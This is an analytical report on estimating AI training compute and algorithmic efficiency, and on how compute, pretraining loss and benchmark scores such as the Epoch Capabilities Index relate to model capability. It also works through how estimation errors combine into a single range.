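| Epoch AI, 2025 | Combined benchmarks, leading models | 6-fold | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess, including post-training | 10-fold | 10^27 |
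| MIRI | Catching up | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2.6 × 10^27 to 3.6 × 10^28 |

The first four rows apply to a leader's next model. The last row is for judging who else can soon build what a leader has already built. For a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP, a follower one year later would need about 5,400 H100s for 90 days if the compute required falls sixfold in that year, 1,600 if it falls 20-fold and 540 if it falls 60-fold.

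Some published rates do not belong in this calculation because they concern the cost of running models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools one such estimate with three for training to estimate how much research a fixed stock of chips could do if AI models did the work. The pooled rate is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.

### Tokens and parameters

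Even with the same year's methods, developers can divide the same compute between model size and training data in very different ways. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so a large model trained on little text can use as much compute as a small model trained on a lot. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into larger models. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study corrected this advice, finding that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. Ho and colleagues calculate that the correction reduced the compute needed for the largest models by a factor of two to four.

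Many developers now deliberately go far beyond 20 training tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more text takes less compute to run, both when serving users and during reinforcement learning. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that leading models exceed the recommended ratio by a factor of up to 100.

The scaling law gives a rough idea of what this costs. Assume that a shortage of parameters raises the loss just as much as an equal shortage of text, and that the part of the loss above E falls in proportion to C^(−p) when a balanced run has compute C. A run with r times the recommended ratio then needs more compute than a balanced run with the same loss, by a factor of

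[(r^p + r^(−p)) ÷ 2]^(1/p)

Gundlach and colleagues measured p as 0.093 and give 0.154 for the Chinchilla study. With these two values, three runs of 10^25 FLOP compare as follows:

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Balanced run with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 10^25 FLOP |
| 200 | 91 billion | 18 trillion | 6.7 to 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2,000 | 29 billion | 58 trillion | 2.2 to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

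A moderate imbalance makes little difference. At 100 times the recommended ratio, most of the compute goes into making the model small instead of making it better at predicting text. Someone who knew only that all three runs used 10^25 FLOP would overestimate the third by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5.

For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which parameters one counts. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 400 per active parameter (37 billion) and 22 per total parameter (671 billion). *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), a set of lecture slides, cites research showing that the amount of text such models need grows with their total parameter count. By that standard, DeepSeek-V3's training data and size were close to balanced.

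### When text runs short

Very large training runs may need more good text than developers have. If China used all 890,000 H200s in CNAS's argument for one 90-day run of 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, a balanced model, with about 20 tokens per parameter, would have 4.7 trillion parameters and need 95 trillion tokens, about six times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. A smaller model trained with the same compute at 200 tokens per parameter would need 300 trillion.

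So far, the supply of training text has roughly kept up with compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year and training datasets 2.5-fold. Keeping model size and data in balance requires text to grow with the square root of compute, or about 2.2-fold a year.

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the same text several times. The formula counts a token every time the model processes it, so four passes through 5 trillion tokens take as much compute as one pass through 20 trillion different ones. But a model learns less from repeated text. According to the slides, practitioners find that going beyond about two passes harms mixture-of-experts models more than ordinary ones. Many Chinese developers mostly build such models, so a shortage of text could limit them before a shortage of chips does.

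Strict filtering makes the data shortage worse. Patel and Han note that a developer who keeps only the best text may have to train on it dozens of times, which gives worse results than using a larger collection of lower average quality. Synthetic text could fill the gap, but they did not test how well it works. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow very rapid AI progress without stopping it.

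### The quality of the text

Better training text has probably contributed more to efficiency than the term "algorithmic progress" suggests. Millidge (2025) argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, but added that real changes in methods had recently begun to matter more.

Patel and Han tested this by training small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 text came from a far larger crawl of the web, filtered by a program trained to recognize useful pages. On ten fairly easy tests, replacing the old text with the new had the same effect as using 12 times more compute. Replacing the old recipe with the new one had the same effect as using 3.7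 times more.

When Patel and Han changed text and recipe together, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, compared with the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two separate results. As with the refinements to the Transformer, multiplying gains measured separately overstates the combined gain. Any estimate that combines separate gains from a list of innovations could be too high for the same reason.

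A rate of 1.57-fold a year is far below the others, partly because the models were small. Small models have little capacity and need carefully chosen text, while large ones can use lower-quality text, so the share due to data may be smaller in large runs. Leading companies may also have better text than the public collections. The choice of test matters too. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, program code and patents, did worse than the older Reddit-based text, probably because the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test might well have reversed the ranking.

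Data can also substitute for size in commercial models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimates that GPT-4o and other mid-2024 models were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 but performed as well or better. The post attributes this to better text late in pretraining and to post-training, including on artificial text.

### Compute that the total leaves out

Some apparent efficiency gains depend on computation done by another model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. If training the teacher took 100 units of compute, the two models together took 103, plus whatever the teacher used to produce its outputs. Counting only the student's 3 units makes this look like a 33-fold gain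 in efficiency.

The right number depends on who is training the model. A company that already has the teacher needs only the 3 units for each additional student. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models this way, with a larger model called Behemoth as the teacher. Someone who can download a strong model, or buy enough of its answers, is in nearly the same position. A developer without access to any such model needs the full 103 units.

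Databases usually record only the student's share of the compute. They also leave out the compute used to generate artificial text and the compute used for reward models, which score a student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Reward models can take substantial compute to train and run. Studies that use these figures count the missing compute as algorithmic progress.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Artificial training data may explain this odd result. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote much of the artificial text used to train Microsoft's phi-4, so some of Microsoft's apparent efficiency probably came from OpenAI's compute.

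Removing distilled models from the data is difficult because developers often don't say which of their models are distilled. The *Rosetta Stone* paper tried to remove them in order to measure what a model's own training run contributes. MIRI kept them in to measure a rate that includes gains from distillation, arguing that followers will learn from existing models whenever they can.

### How much equal runs can differ

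OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b in 2025 with about the same amount of compute, yet the newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from this pair that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year, which compounds to a gain of roughly 30 to 3,000 times over five years. If OpenAI distilled gpt-oss-20b from a larger model, part of the difference comes from the compute used to train that larger model, which this comparison leaves out.

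Training runs from the same period can also differ widely in efficiency. After allowing for compute, developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. In their data, ten times as much compute raises an MMLU-Pro score of 50% to about 69%. At that rate, a 41-fold difference in efficiency means that two models from the same company and period, trained with the same compute, could score 35% and 65%.

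So an outsider who knows a model's compute, developer and date would misjudge its effective compute by a factor of up to about 6 in 80% of cases, and by more in the rest. The leading companies' main models probably vary less, because the sample includes many small and specialized ones. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. But their data end with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI surpassed a few months later with GPT-5, a model that probably took less compute.

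Comparing runs from different dates adds the uncertainty in the yearly rate. For leading models, the central estimates range from 2.7-fold to 10-fold, so a middle value of about fivefold is within a factor of 2 of all of them. Epoch AI's 80% interval around its best guess of tenfold is 2-fold to 50-fold, a factor of 5 in either direction. An error in the rate compounds each year, so a factor of 2 for runs one year apart becomes 4 after two years and 8 after three, and a factor of 5 becomes 25 and then 125. For followers, MIRI's interval of 2-fold to 200-fold allows an error of a factor of 10 after one year.

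## From training compute to a claim about capability

Turning training compute into a claim about what a model can do takes three predictions. Compute predicts the model's pretraining loss well, and loss predicts its test scores loosely. But nobody has a reliable way to predict from those scores how well the model will do tasks outside the test, including the ones a policy is concerned with, such as breaking into computers or doing AI research.

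### From compute to loss

Developers measure loss on text that the model did not see in training. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to "chocolate" and averages such values over a long text. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 41%, since e^(−0.90) is about 0.41. At a loss of 0.76, the probability is about 47%.

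The scaling law predicts the loss quite well when the method and data are fixed. With the exponents from Gundlach and colleagues, 0.093 and 0.154, ten times as much compute removes 19% and 30%, respectively, of the loss above its unavoidable minimum. Developers can measure the exponent for their own methods in small training runs, but outsiders have to guess it.

Outsiders can't easily check how regularly loss changes with training compute for today's leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published losses, but they plotted them against dates. Raschka would have liked to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP.

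### The published loss curves

In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models to support a proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. OpenAI had measured the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

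More compute may explain part of this. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and suggests that it could then have solved its problems, applied two years of research at once and used the chips it had accumulated. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation. The measurement may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artifact and notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text.

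Kaplan replied in December with the losses of Anthropic's models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reproduces the figures, which fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225.

Anthropic's lower loss, 0.237 per token against 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, does not show that its model predicts code better, because each company tested on its own code and they cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a page of code equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company cuts the page into 1,000 tokens and the other cuts it into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so a common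 limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic first.

*Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, says that only the slopes can be compared. Percentages are the safest way to compare them because the number of tokens cancels out. Since mid-2024, the loss has fallen by 16% from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra and by 15% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2.

### From loss to test scores

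Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, go out of use as models approach perfect scores, so old and new models have rarely been tested on the same ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) puts both on one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score at every level of ability. It estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together, so good results on hard benchmarks are the most informative about a model. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so an ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

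Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, using Epoch AI's method and additional internal benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. Scores on the two versions have diverged for recent models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 has 174.6 points on Anthropic's index but 164 on the public one.

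Kaplan's figures give both loss and AECI for these models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

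Lower loss goes with higher scores over the whole period, but the gain in score for a given drop in loss varies widely. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points while their loss fell by only 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, they gained 27 points while their loss fell by 0.141. The three Claude Sonnets gained 10.5 points with no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so a limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The comparison between companies is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Anthropic tested its own models with the best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones.

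Even before any further training, loss is an imperfect guide to how often a model is right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that choosing the model with lower perplexity can mean choosing the less accurate one. Suppose one model always gives the right token a probability of 45% and a wrong token 55%. Its first choice is always wrong, and its loss is 0.80. Another model gives the right token a probability of 99% nine times out of ten and 0.01% the tenth time. It is right 90% of the time, but that one confident mistake raises its loss to 0.93.

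Developers could also influence pretraining loss if a law depended on it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how the size of the training adjustments shrinks toward the end of a run. This would cost almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. Still, Kaplan considers loss a much better guide to capability than total training compute.

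### Why models with the same loss score differently

Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which starts after the developer has measured the pretraining loss. In the best-known example, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, up from GPT-4o's 48%, after extra training that probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Epoch AI and its coauthors at Google DeepMind also report a rise from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. They were not certain that OpenAI had built o1 from GPT-4o, but OpenAI has since published identical losses for the two models, which supports their guess.

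For another case, Epoch AI could use a developer's own published results. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from an existing base model by reinforcement learning alone. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps. Those steps took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model.

The effect is also visible in the overall trend. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that runs into 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) writes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes and that Anthropic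 began using it later. Others attribute the change at Anthropic to AI agents that help with development.

Test scores also depend on how much compute the model may use while it answers. Epoch AI's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, comes from a setting with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, writing that many tokens takes about

2 × 10^11 × 64,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP

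This total excludes the computation that relates the tokens to one another. It is less than a billionth of the compute in a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and an H100 at 8% utilization could perform it in under three minutes. So anyone who has the model can get its best answer to a few questions with very little hardware, but answering thousands of such questions every second would take hundreds of thousands of chips.

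Tools raise scores without more training. Epoch AI and its coauthors report that o3 does much better on tests when it can use tools, and that Anthropic's Claude Code makes the same Claude model much better at programming by giving it access to a programmer's software. A model's training compute doesn't reflect these gains. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that many laws on frontier AI assume that larger pretraining runs are the way to more capable models, and that reasoning at the time of use undermines this assumption.

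### How well compute predicts scores and task length

The *Rosetta Stone* paper, on which the ECI is based, found that ten times as much compute raised capability by about 0.39 on the paper's scale when methods and data stayed the same. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 apart on that scale and 24 apart on the ECI, so 0.39 is about 9 ECI points.

OpenAI's models fit this rate when neither of the two being compared has had reasoning training. GPT-4.5 took roughly 5 to 26 times as much compute as GPT-4o, which should have added 6 to 13 points, and it added about 9. But the rate is an average over very different cases. Meta trained the models within each Llama generation on about the same amount of text, so their compute is roughly proportional to their number of parameters. In Epoch AI's data, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters added 19 points in the Llama 2 generation. In the Llama 3.1 generation,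 going from 8 to 70 billion added 10 points, and going from 70 to 405 billion added fewer than 3. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for the largest Llama 3.1 model runs from 115 to 131.

Because of this spread, a gain in points can't be reliably converted back into compute. Epoch AI's index scores GPT-4o at 128.3 and o1 at 142.3. At 9 points per factor of ten, closing that gap through pretraining alone would have taken about 36 times as much compute. The estimate falls to about 5 times at the Llama 2 rate and rises to about 10,000 times at the rate of the two largest Llama 3.1 models.

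Models trained with nearly equal compute can have very different capability scores. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored 127.7 in July 2024. GPT-5 probably took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and scored 150 in August 2025. A year of algorithmic progress at the sixfold rate and the slightly larger training run explain about 8 points of the 22-point difference. The remaining 14 points are roughly equal to the gain from GPT-4o to o1.

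METR uses a more concrete measure, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Ten times as much compute, which adds 9 points, should therefore make the time horizon about 3.5 times as long.

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a 2025 blog post, tested the relation by matching METR's results with Epoch AI's compute estimates. Models trained with ten times as much compute could do tasks five times as long. Compute explained 73% of the variation in task length, but release date was a better fit. Among OpenAI's GPT models alone, of which there were only four, the increase was 3.2-fold. The author warns that both figures include the effect of better algorithms. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, for example, was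 trained with about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but could do much longer tasks. One commenter objected that METR tests mainly leading models, and that a set with models of all sizes might show a closer relation.

Later results show that such a trend can fail badly. The author calculated that 10^31 FLOP would give a time horizon of two and a half months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, puts the best public models at up to 27 hours. On the same trend line, that horizon requires about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or roughly seven million H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization, which is far more than any known training run has used. The comparison is rough because METR has since moved to new and harder tasks, but that change is unlikely to account for a factor of about 100 in compute.

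Release date has an advantage as a predictor of capability because it reflects everything that improves over time, including chips, methods, data and reinforcement learning. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways to forecast AI agents' scores. Some started from compute and some from release date, and some first predicted a general measure of ability. They used release date for their own forecasts. But a forecast based on release date can't show what an export rule would change, because it stays the same however the rule affects chips.

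### Do the largest budgets produce the leading models?

Defenders of compute as a measure can accept this scatter, because they need only claim that the most capable models come from the developers who spend the most on compute. Epoch AI and its coauthors expect this to remain true, and so expect compute to remain useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

For whole companies, the claim holds up fairly well. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of computing power at the end of 2025 with each developer's best ECI score by then:

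| Developer | H100-equivalents | Best model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | GPT-5.2 | 152.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 |
| Meta's AI lab | 1 million | Llama 4 Maverick | 132.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Grok 4 | 147.4 |

Four of these five developers made the twelve highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's list. OpenAI and Google are in the wrong order, but their intervals overlap. Meta is a real exception. It owned about a tenth of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, but its best model, released that April, scored lower than a version of DeepSeek-V3 released two weeks earlier.

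The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3, about 9 points below Gemini 3 Pro. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that is a lag of seven to eight months. All of China's developers together had access to perhaps 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so Alibaba almost certainly had far fewer than OpenAI or Google, yet its model trailed Google's by only months.

The claim is much less accurate for single training runs. GPT-4.5 was probably OpenAI's largest run up to that time, but it was not the top scorer even when it was released in February 2025. It scored 137.2, with an interval of 131 to 139. OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.3 two months earlier, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 141.6. GPT-5 later beat GPT-4.5 by 13 points with about a fifth of the compute. Among smaller models, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 130.8, at least level with Llama 3.1 405B, whose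 training run was tens of times larger.

Large training runs may still have produced some of the recent jumps in capability. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a 2026 newsletter post, suggests that Anthropic's Claude Mythos may owe its lead to an unusually large increase in training compute that the company can't repeat often. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, unless Mythos is one of the exceptions or its predecessors were very small.

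A company's total computing power is a reasonable guide to whether it will be among the leading AI companies, but the size of its largest training run is a poor one. This is because a company uses most of its chips for experiments, training data and reinforcement learning tasks, which improve its models without making any single run larger.

### From test scores to research and cyberattacks

Policies seldom concern general ability, and a single index score can hide large differences between fields, so Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index. Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Someone worried about automated programming would therefore rank Fable 5.1 first, even though Astra has the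 higher general score.

The cybersecurity index relies on many tests that the general index doesn't include, and Epoch AI warns that a specialized model can have a low general score but be very capable in its own field. A small model trained mainly to find security flaws could therefore be dangerous even if it used little training compute and had an unremarkable ECI. Scores can also be too high because developers can tune their models to popular benchmarks, and there is some evidence that developers who publish their models for download do this more. Chinese developers publish many of theirs, so their real lag behind American companies may be longer than the seven to eight months that the general index implies.

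In AI research, a small gain in score can mean a large gain in useful work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from METR's findings that a moderate rise in ECI recently brought a big increase in the research labor that AI can supply, and that this labor has already about doubled the speed of progress. Davidson had expected a smaller effect. A model that completes most steps of a research project may save little time if a human has to check and repair everything, while a slightly better model may save most of the time. A forecast that is off by only a few points could therefore be badly wrong about how much research AI can do. The value of that labor also depends on chips, which researchers need for experiments, and Davidson thinks a shortage could still slow progress later.

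There is no way to convert training compute into a forecast of abilities that nobody has tested yet. Pachocki, quoted by Davidmanheim, expects "further transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. At the rate of improvement since February, the company would reach Pachocki's range in two and a half to four months. At the earlier rate, it would take one and a half to two and a half years.

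## Combining the errors into one stated range

Each step from chips to effective compute has its own error, and a policy document needs a single range for the result. Multiplying the errors together usually makes that range far too wide. Treating them as independent gives a narrower range, which can be too narrow if several errors share a cause.

### Errors as factors

The chip formula multiplies its terms, so it is convenient to state errors as factors. If an estimate of 100,000 chips is right to within a factor of 3, the true number is between 33,000 and 300,000. This range extends much further above the estimate than below it in number of chips, but both ends are equally far from the estimate on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of the total error is the sum of the logarithms of the separate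 errors.

Independent errors partly offset each other, because some make the result too high and others too low. The standard rule, given for example in notes on measurement from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, is to add them in quadrature, which means squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. For errors of factors f₁, f₂ and so on, the combined factor F follows from

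ln F = √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …]

Two independent errors of a factor of 2 thus combine to a factor of 2.7, not 4. If each f describes a 90% range and the logarithms of the errors roughly follow a bell curve, F also describes a 90% range. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates*, an essay on rough calculation, points out that the bell curve is a better approximation near the middle than at the extremes, so the rule is less reliable for a 99.9% range.

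Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's computing power can be used to test the rule, because it gives a 90% range for every intermediate quantity. The ranges extend from the middle in either direction by a factor of 1.17 for Google's stock of chips, 1.26 for the share in operation and 1.45 for DeepMind's share of the operating chips. The rule combines these into a factor of 1.59. Epoch AI's simulation gave 1.01 to 2.55 million H100-equivalents, which is also a factor of 1.59. Multiplying the three low ends and then the three high ends would have given 0.75 to 3.4 million. Teaching notes from Oregon State University call this worst-case method pessimistic and often unrealistic.

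### A worked range

Suppose a developer operates a million H100-equivalents, and its largest run uses 9% of them for 90 days at 40% utilization. The run takes 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. If methods have become five times as efficient in a year, that equals 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, measured against the previous year's methods. The errors below are illustrative 90% ranges.

| Step | Error (factor) | Share of the sum of squares | Combined factor if this step were exact |
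|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.5 | 6% | 5.0 |
| Run's share and duration | 3 | 44% | 3.5 |
| Utilization | 1.5 | 6% | 5.0 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 44% | 3.5 |

If the errors are independent, the first three combine to a factor of about 3.5 for training compute, and all four combine to a factor of about 5 for effective compute. The run would then use between 8 × 10^25 and 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and its effective compute would be between 2.7 × 10^26 and 7.3 × 10^27. If all four errors reach their limits in the same direction, they multiply to a factor of about 20. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four true values are above their ranges is 1 in 160,000.

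At 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for every tenfold increase in compute, a factor of 5 in compute amounts to only 6 or 7 points, or about half a year of progress at the recent pace. A factor of 20 amounts to 12 points. These figures leave out the error in converting compute to capability, which can be larger, as with the 14 unexplained points between Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-5.

The example applies to a developer that outsiders know fairly well. When they know only a company's total number of chips, the error in the run's share and duration is a factor of 4 to 5, and for a country it is about 10. The uncertainty in algorithmic efficiency may also be larger than a factor of 3. Epoch AI's range for the yearly gain is a factor of 5 in either direction, but that is an 80% range. A 90% range is 1.28 times as wide on a logarithmic scale, which turns the factor of 5 into 8. Epoch AI makes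 the same conversion for an Amazon data center in Madison, Mississippi, where an 80% range of 213,000 to 480,000 chips becomes a 90% range of 190,000 to 540,000. Combining these larger errors with a factor of 1.5 for the chips and 1.6 for utilization gives a total factor of about 14 for a company and 23 for a country.

### Which step to improve first

Because the rule squares the errors, the largest ones account for most of the total. In the example, a perfect chip count would reduce the combined factor only from 5.2 to 5.0, while cutting the error in the run's share and duration from a factor of 3 to 1.5 would reduce it to 3.7. Counting chips more carefully helps mainly when the count is very poor, as it is for smuggled chips. CNAS's range for those in 2024 amounted to a factor of almost 7 in either direction.

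The most useful single disclosure would be the run's chip-hours, which would remove the first two errors. Outsiders would then know training compute to within a factor of 1.5 and effective compute to within a factor of 3.2. But the error in algorithmic efficiency compounds over time, reaching a factor of 9 for runs two years apart. The combined factor for all the errors then rises to 12, and efficiency accounts for three-quarters of the sum of squares. For comparisons between new and older models, it is therefore most useful to reduce the efficiency error first.

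### Errors that the calculation misses

The errors may have a common cause. An analyst who overrates a developer, for instance, may overestimate the size of its training run, its chip utilization and the quality of its methods. If every pair of errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the combined factor would be about 11, halfway between the independent case and the worst case on a logarithmic scale.

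Epoch AI's model of DeepMind includes one such correlation. DeepMind uses part of the chips in Google's cloud business and part of the rest, and Epoch AI had to guess both shares. It gave the two guesses a correlation of 50%, which widens the range for DeepMind's overall share from about 29 percentage points to 35. It treated its counts of Google's Nvidia chips and Google's own TPUs as independent but called this "a simplification". A mistake about Google's total purchases would push both counts in the same direction. But if Google bought more TPUs than Epoch AI thinks, it may have bought fewer Nvidia chips, and the errors would offset each other.

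A range also can't correct a bias that most estimators share. Public estimates of the compute used to train Claude have typically been too high, according to Kaplan. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, made the same point. Averaging ten estimates that are all too high makes the result look more certain without making it more accurate. The remedy is to correct the central estimate before putting a range around it. If estimates for a developer usually turn out to be twice the true value, the 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in the example should become 1.4 × 10^26.

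Estimates that depend on one another can create the same false confidence. Epoch AI uses its estimates of chip sales to estimate who owns AI chips, and then uses both to estimate what DeepMind and Meta's lab have. Its figures on the memory and silicon used in AI chips also start from the sales estimates, and Epoch AI warns that "any error there propagates downstream". If it assumed too low a price for Nvidia's chips, all these figures would be too high, so their agreement would not be evidence that the price was right.

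A check can also stop being independent of the estimate it tests. Epoch AI once found a bug that had made its count of H100s and H200s too low. The corrected count was higher than Nvidia's own disclosure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count almost back to where it had been. This was a reasonable use of Nvidia's figure, but that figure can no longer serve as a separate test of the count. Similarly, Epoch AI estimates some models' training compute from their benchmark scores, and it tells users to exclude these models when studying how compute affects scores, because including them would make the reasoning circular.

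Adding an estimate from a separate method helps, but the gain can be modest. Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's computing power, one from electricity and one from cloud spending, have errors of a factor of about 1.3 and 1.5. If the two are independent, combining them would reduce the error from about 1.3 to about 1.25.

The input ranges can themselves be too narrow. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* acknowledges "some guesswork" in them, and the documentation calls the range for Meta's lab "pretty rough". The sales database puts Huawei's 2025 production at 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI based that range on SemiAnalysis's count of Ascend 910C chips because it was the most detailed. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 of these chips, half as many as Epoch AI assumed. If Bloomberg was right, Huawei's total production would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents,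 far below that range.

### When errors cancel

An error cancels in a comparison if it affects both sides by the same factor. Suppose one party has 300,000 chips and another has 100,000 of the same type, and each count is right to within a factor of 1.5. If both parties run their chips at the same utilization, only the errors in the two counts remain. If those errors are independent, they combine to a factor of 1.8, so the true ratio is between 1.7 and 5.3.

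But the two parties' utilization may differ even when an analyst assumes it is equal. If each party's utilization can differ from the assumed value by a factor of 1.5, independently of the other's, the error in the ratio rises to a factor of 2.25. If all four errors from the worked example apply to each side and none are shared, it rises to a factor of 10, twice the error of a single estimate. The comparison could then no longer show which party was ahead. Analysts therefore need a reason to believe that a term is about the same for both sides before they let it cancel.

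Epoch AI's figures for Chinese computing power leave out smuggled chips, an error that affects only one side. Based on ChinaTalk's estimates for chips inside China, the omission would overstate the American lead by a factor of 1.3, or 1.1 to 2.0 across ChinaTalk's range for smuggling.

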